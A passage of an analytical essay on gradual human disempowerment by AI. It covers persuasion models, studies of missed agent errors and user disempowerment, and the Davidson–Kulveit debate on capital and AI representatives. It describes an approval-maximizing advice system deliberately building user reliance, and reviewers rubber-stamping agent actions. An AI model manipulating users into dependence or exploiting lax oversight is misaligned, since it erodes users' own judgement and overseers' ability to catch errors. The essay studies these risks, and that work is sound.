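| Effect of messages (a) | Attention to wants (r) | Weight of own disposition | Want if disposition is 2 | Want if disposition is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 1 | below 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

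In this model, outside influence dilutes a person's input but removes it completely only when a is 1. Step 3 of the objection, which claims that people supply no independent input, therefore requires total persuasion. Dilution can still be severe. In the second row, shifting the disposition by three burgers changes the want by only about half a burger. The messages in the third row are just as strong, but more than half of the weight stays with people because the sender mostly echoes what they already want. A sender who responds to people's wants can therefore be much less of a threat than an equally persuasive sender who ignores them.

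The model holds the disposition fixed, but Bowles gives good reason to doubt that it is. Suppose instead that the want settles quickly each month and the disposition then shifts 1 per cent of the way toward it, as when a habit slowly becomes a taste. In the first row, the want lies a third of the way from the disposition to the sender's aim, so each month the disposition covers a third of 1 per cent of the remaining distance. It would close half of the original gap in about seventeen years. Given enough time, the person would come to want ten burgers without any help from the chain, even though *a* never rose above 0.5.

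Steady pressure in one direction can therefore accomplish what no single message could, unless something renews the disposition. The body partly renews it, since hunger, pain and tiredness return whatever anybody says about them. Friends whose tastes the sender never reached may also help renew it, and children don't inherit their parents' habits at birth. Opposing senders can also cancel out. If a rival chain sells salads with equal success, the average aim may end up close to what people would have wanted anyway. Hayek hoped for this, but senders don't cancel out when they all want the same thing, as in Galbraith's example of advertising for goods in general.

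### Whether it helps that the persuaders are human

A defender of the inputs reply can also answer that the restaurant chain's aim is itself a human want, since its owners want money and its managers want promotion. In the second row of the table, the customer has 18 per cent of the weight and the chain has 82 per cent, so all of it belongs to people. Newspaper editors, priests and advertising copywriters are as much a part of humanity as their audiences. As long as people do the shaping, even the wants a person gets from others come from within the human population, and outcomes that follow those wants depend on human inputs.

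This is correct, and it answers the objection in its strict form. Step 4 concerns people in general, who have been supplying wants all along, to one another as well as to the market. The circle would break if a sender had an aim that didn't depend on what any person wants. A chatbot that recommends burgers because the chain's owner told it to is still passing on a human aim. The case is less clear if a company trains a system to keep people watching and the system promotes outrage because that turned out to work, since people chose the goal but nobody wanted the outrage.

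The answer gives little comfort to the people whose wants the owner is shaping, even though the owner is human. Suppose that the chain addresses a million people, again with a at 0.9 and r at 0.5. If everyone's own liking for burgers rose by three a month, the average want would rise by about half a burger. If the owner alone raised the aim by three, the average want would rise by about two and a half. The owner would have four and a half times as much effect as the million people together. Lukes would call this power if it went against their interests.

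The people being persuaded might not even notice if a machine replaced the owner. If the machine had the same aim and methods, their own dispositions would have a weight of 18 per cent before and after. The persuaders would be the first to lose influence. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the inputs reply to rally the public, because where shaping is already strong and one-sided, much of the human input at risk belongs to a few owners, editors and politicians.

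The audience still has reasons to care who does the persuading. A human owner gets old, has neighbours, and usually needs employees who might refuse to help with something vicious. Customers can sue the owner, vote for laws against the advertisements or change the owner's mind. A change to machines may also alter the value of *a*, which is unlikely to stay the same if an AI system can hold a persuasive conversation with every customer every day.

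### Advice that people stop checking

So far, a has been a constant. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) studies what happens when influence grows with use, taking the case of an AI system that can only give advice. Such a system seems safe because people are free to ignore it, much as Galbraith's consumers were free to escape advertising. Oberman points out that although people have this freedom in each exchange, the danger lies in the whole relationship. For example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them and after a year could not find the way alone. The person still has the same goals but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

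In the model, ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it changes according to

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how much the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, a person who started with no reliance would follow the advice 63 per cent of the time after a hundred such messages. If δ is also 0.01, reliance levels off at one half.

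Oberman then asks when a system that learns to maximize its users' approval would build reliance. He assumes that people who already defer to the system second-guess it less and so rate it more highly. In his numerical example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units. It also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round, with each round counting for 5 per cent less than the one before. The later gains add up to at most 0.097 in a session of fifteen rounds, so the best policy is just to answer the question, but in a session of sixteen they reach 0.102 and outweigh the initial loss. If the relationship has no end, the best policy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47 per cent of the time, and then stop.

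He measures the person's power by the result they could still guarantee no matter what the system advised. In the example, the person values a hard task and would always choose it without the system, but the system's useful answers steer them to an easier one. Their guaranteed result falls from 1 to 1 − ε, or about 0.53 after the 64 messages. No single message does much harm, and a safety check at launch would find that ε was zero. Capping ε from outside would limit the loss of this guarantee, and wiping the system's memory often enough would remove the reason to build reliance, but neither measure would undo what the person had already done on bad advice.

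Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature. He assumes the extra approval rather than measuring it, and he leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a strange detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. More advice could give such a person more influence over the result. Researchers who analyse chat logs find some users deferring to AI systems, but that doesn't establish how fast deference grows.

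He also leaves changes in what people want for future work, so his result covers following advice, not manufactured wants. The two could easily combine. If reliance on an assistant raised a from 0.5 to 0.9 while r stayed at 0.5, the weight of a person's own disposition would fall from 67 to 18 per cent, even if the sender's aim never changed and nobody received an especially persuasive message. Hayek counted on rival sellers and the example of other consumers to prevent any one producer from determining what people want. Someone who asks a single assistant what to eat, what to buy and whom to vote for hears less from rival sellers, and their neighbours may be asking the same assistant.

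## When an AI replaces a human input and when it carries one

People can rely on a machine and still decide what it does. A dishwasher replaces its owner's labour, but it still runs when the owner wants clean plates. AI systems can take over thinking as well as labour, so it is harder to tell which human inputs remain when people hand them a task.

An AI system *replaces* a human input if the outcome depended on that input before the system took over and no longer does. It *carries* the input if the outcome still depends on it, through the system. When the input is what a person wants, the system carries it if the result would change with the person's wishes, as it did with the voting bloc that followed people but not with the bloc that only agreed with them. A system that follows someone's wishes this year may stop next year, and the person then keeps their influence only if they can notice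 the error and correct it.

The same AI system can replace a human input or carry one, depending on how people use it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that researchers should find out where people delegate decisions to AI instead of assuming that they do.

### One family's shopping

Suppose that a family of four spends $200 a week on groceries, and that in March they decide to stop eating meat.

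If a parent uses an AI tool only to compare prices, the parent still chooses what to buy. If the family no longer wants meat, the parent leaves it out of the next order, and the parent may still spot a wrong price at the checkout. The tool does some of the arithmetic and may influence the parent by listing some products first, but the family's wants reach the shop much as they did before.

The family could instead tell an agent to order the usual things for under $200 and leave out meat. The agent then picks the shop and the brands. The order still changes when the family's wishes change, as long as somebody updates the instruction and the agent follows it. If a chicken arrives, they will see it when they unpack the bags. But they probably won't notice that the agent paid $15 more than another shop would have charged, because nobody compared prices. The agent carries their wish to avoid meat,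 but it has replaced their judgement about prices, and a mistake about prices could last for years.

Many people seem to want some division like this. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants distinguished how much of the work an AI should do from who should have authority over important decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for their own sake, as a parent might enjoy choosing fruit.

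A proxy needs no instructions, because it predicts what the family would choose. It might do this very well until the family's wishes change in March. Then it keeps ordering chicken until something reveals the change, such as a complaint or a returned package. A proxy that learns from returns will follow the family's wishes after a delay. One that learns only from past orders, including its own, may never stop, because those orders show the household buying chicken every week.

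Accuracy is weak evidence that a proxy carries what anyone wants. If 90 families out of 100 drink milk, a proxy that orders milk for all of them is right 90 per cent of the time. But it uses no information about any particular family, and it would keep ordering milk for a family that had just given it up. Language models that imitate individuals, sometimes called digital twins, can fail in the same way. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires. Many models gave answers close to the typical ones, so a low average error did not show that a model had captured the individual.

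*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Peng and colleagues of AI twins, each built from hundreds of one person's answers. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's, which means one set accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that the twins did only modestly better than a model with no data about the individual. Groceries are probably easier to predict than opinions, since most families buy much the same things every week, but a sudden change like the one in March would be hardest for a proxy to predict.

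The last case is a system that acts on aims nobody currently holds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents with no accountable person behind them, either because someone designed them that way or because they kept running after that person died. Suppose the grandfather had paid for an agent to keep the family's garage full of tinned beef, and only he could change its instructions. While he lived, the agent carried his wishes, because he could change its instructions if he changed his mind. After his death, the family would notice the tins at once, but the tins would keep coming whatever anyone alive wanted.

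An agent that fills one garage with beef is a nuisance, but if agents like it came to control much of the money in the food market, farmers would raise cattle to meet their demand.

### How often people catch mistakes

Most of the evidence on whether people check what agents do comes from programmers, who were the first to use them heavily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it work without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the number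 of interruptions doesn't show how many errors users missed.

Experiments can reveal this because the researchers plant the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the standard checks. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults. For 79 per cent of the faults they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily found faults that made a check fail, and such a failure seemed to make them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference was statistically significant.

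People seem to check an agent's plans more carefully than its individual actions. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the request came early in the session and about 5 per cent when it came after fifty or more requests. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check.

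If shoppers behave like programmers, the family might read a proposed menu for the week and change it, then approve sixty items without looking. Their wishes about what to eat would still influence what was bought, but their judgement about brands and prices mostly would not, even though someone had formally approved every purchase.

Better displays may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned how an agent's steps appear on screen, which made reviewers more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Close checking also uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed changes step by step, but one interviewee said following an agent too closely made the user "more of a maintainer of AI".

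According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), keeping a person in the loop is a solution only if that person can independently see what happens in it. The family meets this condition when they unpack the bags, but not if they see only the agent's own summary of how well it shopped.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

An assistant that only talks can also fail to carry what a person wants. Suppose someone cares about a local forest but has little time, and asks an assistant to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their view and they send it anyway, the planners receive a view the sender doesn't hold.

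*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so in the paper's example, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a satellite receiver has not been disempowered. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant they studied.

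The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models read them to protect privacy. One model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

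A conversation rarely reveals a person's values or what they do afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. That potential exists when, for example, an assistant confirms a delusion or a user hands over one personal decision after another. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and severe potential for distorted actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of conversations about software.

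The study also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had drafted, which they later regretted. The study found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but people may not notice these or mention them to the assistant.

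Users did not seem to mind most of this at the time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were much lower where users seemed to have acted against their values, as one would expect if they had noticed the mistake. But ratings stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Training an assistant on such ratings alone would therefore tend to reward errors that users do not notice.

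In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was newer models, a change in who gave ratings, or users' growing willingness to confide in the assistant.

The study covers one company's product and analyzes each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who regretted a message a month later and never said so. It also can't show what the same people would have believed or done without the assistant, and some of them might have found equally bad advice elsewhere. It measures whether individuals act on their own values, but not whether economies or governments still depend on people. On that larger question, the study mainly supports the concern that people may be least likely to correct errors they like.

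### Owners with capable advisers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people might keep their influence by owning capital, even if machines did all the work and made nearly all the decisions. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital such as shares, land and data centres, and capable AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to people. If they did earn wages, competition might push these down to little more than the cost of the computers they run on, because it is quick to build more computers, and the systems would have almost nothing to spend on their own aims. If their wages stayed high, governments could tax those wages and give the money to people.

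Davidson thinks that culture would still cater to people, because they would be the paying audience even if machines produced nearly all films and songs. The leaders of powerful states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough that they could probably coordinate to prevent it. The process would also be gradual, so people would have time to respond. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI might increase people's effective control if the AI was competent and really served them. In the family's case, an agent that bought exactly what they would have chosen after hours of research might carry their wants better than their own hurried shopping did.

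Capital determines how much effect its owner's wants have, but it is not itself a human input, since a data centre supplies no human thought or consent. The owner need not understand the business. In a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a commenter admitted having little idea what companies do with shareholders' money, but pointed out that shareholders still benefit and could spend the proceeds on art if they liked. On this view, machines could replace the owner's judgement about production while the owner's wants still determined how the profits were spent.

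AI could even extend some people's influence. Few residents go to meetings about their town's budget, but an AI delegate could argue for each resident who stayed at home. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a model in which such delegates spread influence more equally and satisfy minorities more often. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from an online experiment in Brazil to examine whether personal models can predict what citizens think of proposals they have not yet considered. Because a personal model stands in for the resident, the budget would depend on what residents want only as far as their models had learned it.

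Ownership gives the family in the shopping example much less protection. Suppose the parents lose their jobs to machines and have savings of $10,000. At a 5 per cent return, the savings would earn $500 a year, or less than $10 a week for groceries. If AI made capital so productive that the return rose to 30 per cent, they would have about $58 a week. Their agent could follow their wishes perfectly and still have almost no effect on what farmers grow. A neighbour with $2 million would receive $100,000 a year even at 5 per cent.

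*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts something similar on a larger scale. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.) The paper argues that as machines replace labour, society has less incentive to care about people, and those who already have power become harder to displace.

### Kulveit on personal AI representatives

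Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that owning something on paper may not be enough to control it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name. Centuries ago, a king had a lot of say over customs duties and could use the revenue. Now he has very little say, and British tax policy would stay the same if his wishes changed. Kulveit suggests that people could end up in the same position, with machines earning money in their name and spending it in ways they barely influence.

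Property also depends on a state that enforces it. Davidson asked why it would depend on the state any more than it does today. Another participant answered on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. A further commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison with kings. Parliament's supporters beheaded one English king and drove another into exile, which sounds more like an AI takeover than gradual, unnoticed disempowerment.

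In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit imagines that everybody has an AI that faithfully serves them. He supposes, with numbers invented for illustration, that people now have 60 per cent of the agency in the world, companies 20 per cent and states 20 per cent. Companies and states would presumably get AI representatives too, and could pay for more powerful ones.

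Kulveit thinks this would change the balance between people and companies, because companies now have to think with human brains. A person who sues a big company faces better-paid lawyers, but may still outwit them because they are human. A cheap personal assistant would have a much worse chance against the most powerful model a company could afford. Companies could also design thousands of AI agents to work together, while the assistants of thousands of individuals would have to reconcile different aims. He concludes that personal representatives would help somewhat, but people would also need institutions like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

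The 60–20–20 split does not show by itself that people would lose influence. Suppose that AI makes people p times as capable and makes companies and states q times as capable. Then

people's share = 60p / (60p + 40q).

If p and q are equal, people keep their 60 per cent however powerful AI becomes. If p is 10 and q is 15, their share falls to 50 per cent. If p is 10 and q is 100, it falls to about 13 per cent, even though each person can do ten times as much as before. Kulveit's argument therefore depends on AI helping companies and states more than it helps people. Like a falling share of effort, a falling share of agency is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how much influence people have lost.

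A small experiment supports the claim that stronger representatives get better results. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who could not intervene once trading began. In some rounds, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. People with weaker agents rated their deals just as fair as people with stronger agents did, and of the 28 people who had each model for one round, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

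The agents carried their owners' wants in many respects. One employee asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy and got one. Another's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which matched his taste but not his needs. However, owners with weaker agents could not tell that those agents were costing them money, so they had no reason to ask for better ones. The participants were colleagues trading for small sums, which is very different from a customer dealing with a large company. But a large company would have more reason to exploit a gap between its agent and the customer's.

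### Whose influence would disappear

Davidson and other critics doubt that a loss for ordinary people would be a loss for humanity as a whole. Companies have shareholders and states have rulers, so some of the 40 per cent in Kulveit's split may reflect what particular people want. If people's share fell to 13 per cent, the rest might go to a few owners and officials. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve AI systems that don't do what people want or end in a concentration of power. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what people want is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

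Kulveit answers that large institutions don't simply do what the people at the top want, and that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it. If a government's AI systems serve the government as an institution, he argues, its officials may end up approving decisions they had no real part in. The systems could instead serve the president personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials who saw this coming would not change the systems' goals. Neither has much evidence, because no government has yet run mainly on AI.

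The test for replacement can have different results for different people. Suppose ten people own nearly everything and their AI agents follow their wishes exactly. Human wants would still determine what farms and factories produced, so the critics are right that humanity would not have lost its influence. But the agents would have replaced everyone else's inputs as completely as if they followed nobody's wishes.

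The distinction still affects what people should do about disempowerment. Wider ownership would help against concentration. Davidson suggests that a state could tax AI, give everyone money to invest, and let them spend only the returns. At a 5 per cent annual return, the family would need $208,000 to keep spending $200 a week on groceries. Wider ownership would achieve much less if companies had stopped responding to their owners.

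The two outcomes may also differ in how easily people could reverse them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Ten owners might quarrel, change their minds or leave their property to heirs with other ideas, and some of the owners or heirs might then share what they had. Nobody alive can instruct a system like the grandfather's agent, so there would be no one to persuade to share.

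## Whether AI replacement differs from earlier losses of influence

Long before AI, social and technological changes moved influence between people or altered which human work mattered. When power looms replaced hand weavers in nineteenth-century Britain, the weavers lost most of their bargaining power, while mill owners and mechanics gained some. Conquerors take influence from the people they conquer, and officials in a new bureaucracy take it from local leaders. Premise 3 of the inputs reply is that AI could move influence away from people altogether.

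### The distinctiveness claim

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a way to state this claim exactly. It describes collective decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a matter if their members act together. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the matter. In a five-person committee that decides by majority, for example, every group of three is a minimal coalition. Conquests and new machines changed which people belonged to the minimal coalitions, and sometimes how many people were needed to form one. According to the distinctiveness claim, AI could bring about a society in which no minimal coalition contains any people.

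The claim is compatible with earlier falls in total human influence. When farming spread, for example, foragers lost much of their say over how they lived, and farmers gained little. But earlier changes always left at least a few people whose work was needed and who could withhold it. Farming needed people to clear the land. Oil money and precision weapons reduced rulers' need for taxpayers and soldiers, but people still had to run the wells and fire the missiles.

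That minimum could disappear suddenly at the end of a gradual process. Suppose a port automates every job except operating one crane. The crane's operator can now stop the whole port and may be able to demand a very high wage. Once the port automates the crane too, no dockworker can stop the port. So if AI does most of the work in an industry, the few people who remain may have more bargaining power than before, until AI replaces them too.

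Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) makes a similar claim about culture. The printing press and recommendation algorithms changed how people took part in culture, but AI could in principle replace their participation entirely, because it can produce, select and pass on culture by itself. Davidson criticizes much of the case for gradual disempowerment, but grants in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that culture would no longer have to keep people productive, and therefore alive, once AI made their labour obsolete.

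### States and companies as artificial agents

Critics who see continuity think people handed over control centuries ago. Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, argues that people have long been building artificial agents with superhuman powers, namely states and corporations. The modern versions can function in very different places and with almost any members. Runciman traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who called the state an "artificial man". Hobbes preferred monarchy even though a monarch might be a fool, because the state was supposed to work as long as somebody was in charge. Runciman calls the transformation that modern states and corporations helped bring about the First Singularity, after the singularity that some futurists expect from AI.

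A state that works in much the same way whoever staffs it depends very little on any particular official, but it could still fail if every official stopped work, as Wolfgang Kapp found in 1920. Runciman makes a similar distinction, writing that states and corporations have not yet fully escaped their human make-up and that thinking machines may change this. His history therefore supports both the critics' view that people have not been steering and the view that AI could be different.

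In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, one critic proposed testing whether people have any control to lose by asking whether a majority of a country's citizens could get a particular company to switch off a particular data centre. In a liberal democracy, they can't reliably do this because of legal protections, and even a supermajority couldn't do it quickly. The critic concluded that one could reasonably argue that the problem is old and that AI has not obviously made it worse than concentrated wealth has.

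Another participant answered that a large majority who cared enough could probably get a law passed, since members of Congress want to keep their seats. A majority that fails may consist mostly of people with little power, which would show that influence is unequal among people, not that people as a whole have lost it. Someone replied that the same inequality could quickly come to favour superintelligent AI.

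The second participant seems to be right about the present. Americans can amend their constitution if two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states agree. That coalition is very hard to assemble and easy to block, but it consists of people. The critic's test requires that a majority get what it wants soon, which is too strict for the inputs reply. That reply requires only that some realistic change in what people want would lead to a different outcome.

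One participant suggested that algorithmic trading and automated marketing already turn money into influence by processing information about people, and saw gradual disempowerment as a continuation of this trend. Another objected that any such trend is at most a couple of decades old.

Trading programs make decisions faster than anyone could review them. In May 2010, they helped cause American share prices to fall by about 9 per cent and recover most of the loss within roughly half an hour. The exchanges then cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading. The programs had replaced human judgement for that half hour, but their owners were running them for profit, and people could still change the rules afterwards.

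Economic growth has often weakened ruling groups without anyone attacking them. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit and colleagues' paper, gave the example of the aristocracy losing influence because of the Industrial Revolution. Similarly, Duvenaud told Wiblin that kings began by owning everything and became figureheads as new wealth grew up around them. These are good precedents for how people might lose influence while keeping their property and titles, but not for where that influence might go, because the manufacturers and members of parliament who gained it were people.

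### Enslaved and colonised people

Kings may seem too mild an example, because many people have lost nearly all say over their own lives. Runciman mentions the teams of slaves who built the Egyptian pyramids, bound together for their strength and given no part in the decisions. Egyptologists now think that conscripted and paid workers did much of the building, but the example fits any system of forced labour. It would not have comforted such workers to hear that humanity had kept its influence because the overseer was human.

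Slaveholders and colonial rulers still needed the people they dominated, however, and this sometimes gave those people a way to regain influence. In 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against the planters, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. Britain could govern hundreds of millions of Indians with a few thousand British officials only because Indian clerks, soldiers and police officers did most of the work. In his non-cooperation campaigns, Gandhi asked Indians to stop helping. The campaigns did not end British rule by themselves, but they made it harder to sustain.

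Colonised people were in a much weaker position where the colonists wanted their land and had little use for their labour. British settlers in Tasmania took land for sheep in the early nineteenth century, and within about thirty years violence and disease had reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred. This may be the closest human precedent for what Duvenaud fears, because the settlers needed almost nothing that Aboriginal people could refuse to supply.

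For humanity as a whole, AI replacement differs in kind from these cases, because the planters and settlers were people and their wants were human inputs. For the people who lost, it differs mostly in degree. The Tasmanians had no more influence over the settlers than an unemployed worker would have over an automated economy. They did share a species with the settlers, and human conquerors can have critics at home, feel ashamed or marry into the conquered population, but this did not help most of the Tasmanians.

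### Draught horses

Around 1915, the United States had about 26 million horses and mules, most of which worked on farms or pulled loads. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them, it had only about 3 million. The weavers, by contrast, lost their place to other people.

Economists often respond to predictions of mass unemployment by saying that people can always find something useful to do at some wage. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but points out that employers don't hire twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, partly because the law forbids it and partly because the children would be too much trouble. Wiblin adds that machines might eventually do everything people do for less than it costs to feed a person. Something similar happened to horses. A horse could still haul goods in 1960, but if it did three dollars' worth of hauling a day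 and cost five dollars to keep, its owner was better off without it.

Horses could delay the ploughing by refusing to pull, but they bought nothing themselves. Farmers grew oats because the horses' owners bought them, and an owner who replaced his horse with a tractor bought fuel instead. A person who loses a job can still own shares, buy food, vote or sue. Human wants can therefore affect what an economy produces even if it has no use for human work, whereas horses that were no longer needed for work could affect it only through owners who cared about them.

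People differ from horses in kind, then, as long as their other inputs, such as votes and property, survive the loss of their labour. Duvenaud gives a reason to doubt that they would. He thinks that if people's only income came from the government, many would feel forced to become full-time activists to get more of it. Politics would become unstable, and governments that found a way to sideline their citizens would have an advantage over others. If he is right, votes and property depend partly on people's work, and the difference from horses might be only one of degree.

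The United States still has several million horses, largely because people enjoy riding them. In Barry's terms, these horses are lucky. If machines looked after humans for reasons of their own, humans would be in the same position, however well they lived.

### Descendants with strange values

Robin Hanson, who worries that human cultures are drifting, doubts that people concerned about changing values should focus on AI. He argues that humans can already hold a very wide range of values, with no obvious limit. Genetic engineering could widen that range, and so could emulations, which are computer copies of human brains that people might edit directly. AI could in principle have any values, but he expects that for some time AI systems will fill social roles close to those of humans.

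Garfinkel replied that human biology creates at least very strong biases toward certain values, which AI systems would not need to share. He also doubts that changing values caused the largest changes in history. People did not take up farming because they had become less egalitarian or more willing to risk disease, and to a significant degree their values changed after their technology and economy did. Another participant pointed out, as a counterexample, that for centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China, even compared with southern China, whose climate and crops are more like India's.

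Hanson's point is about which values the future will contain, while the inputs reply is about whether outcomes will depend on what people want. Suppose that in 2400 people care only about chess, and the economy produces little except boards, clocks and tournaments. If people grew tired of chess and took up gardening, the economy would start to produce spades. But an economy of machines that held chess tournaments for their own purposes would keep holding them even if people lost interest.

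Someone alive today who thinks a world of chess would be a terrible waste has no reason to prefer one of these economies to the other. Whether AI replacement differs from earlier losses of influence depends on how one judges the future. Judged by present values, strange descendants and strange machines are much the same problem, and AI makes it worse only by allowing a wider range of values and perhaps faster change. But for someone who wants future people to have a say in how they live, the fact that the descendants are people is decisive.

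### Tasks that AI does and decisions that leave people

Whether AI could replace people is separate from how far it has done so by late 2026. Driving is one of the clearest cases of replacement. Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

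On these trips the software has replaced a driver's labour and a driver's judgement about when to brake. The passenger still chooses the destination, and people at the company and in government can still decide which streets the cars may use. A count of driverless miles measures how much driving machines do, but not who makes these other decisions.

Skorburg contrasts Waymo's cars with agents built on language models, which are much more capable than they are reliable. He thinks this gap protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now, but expects it to close. He worries most that people will rebuild their work around AI as it does. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud describes how this could shift decisions to AI as well as tasks. Once machines operate better than surgeons do, a hospital that lets a human operate will look reckless, so surgeons can lose their authority without anyone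 wanting them to.

Machines may also displace people's values while people stay in their jobs, a change that a count of jobs would not show. Sharma and colleagues describe teams of people and AI whose output no longer reflects the values that people working alone would have expressed. If such teams work faster or better than people alone, they will win customers, and more and more of the important work will be out of line with human values.

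*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on AI adoption don't distinguish uses that give people more influence from uses that take it away. If everybody has AI write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important. The post suggests that a better sign of trouble is people approving the AI's decisions without checking them. Researchers can test for this by planting mistakes, as in the experiment where programmers missed most of the faults hidden in an agent's code.

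A reader of the post replied that such tests mostly catch failures that somebody expected. A reviewer may also see a mistake and say nothing for fear of becoming liable, or the organization may respond too slowly to a correct warning. In either case the reviewer would pass the test, but the decision would not depend on the reviewer.

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists records that could help separate tasks from decisions, including how many AI-assisted decisions a person reviews, how often people override the system, and how often someone reverses an automated decision. Worldwide data on these do not yet exist, and they would need careful interpretation. If a bank's staff override 1 per cent of an AI system's loan decisions, either the system is nearly always right or the staff have stopped checking. Planting mistakes for the staff to catch could show which. Until such data exist, it is much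 easier to show that AI does a great deal of work than that important decisions no longer depend on people.

### Attempts to build an index

Moon and Boudreaux note that there is no widely accepted measure of the loss of human influence. They propose three, all based on decisive coalitions: how these coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. The committee of five people and an AI system with a growing bloc of votes illustrates what these measures can detect. The figures below give the number of minimal coalitions that can pass a motion, counting the AI system's bloc as one member.

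| Bloc's votes | Minimal coalitions | Those with people only | Those with no people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

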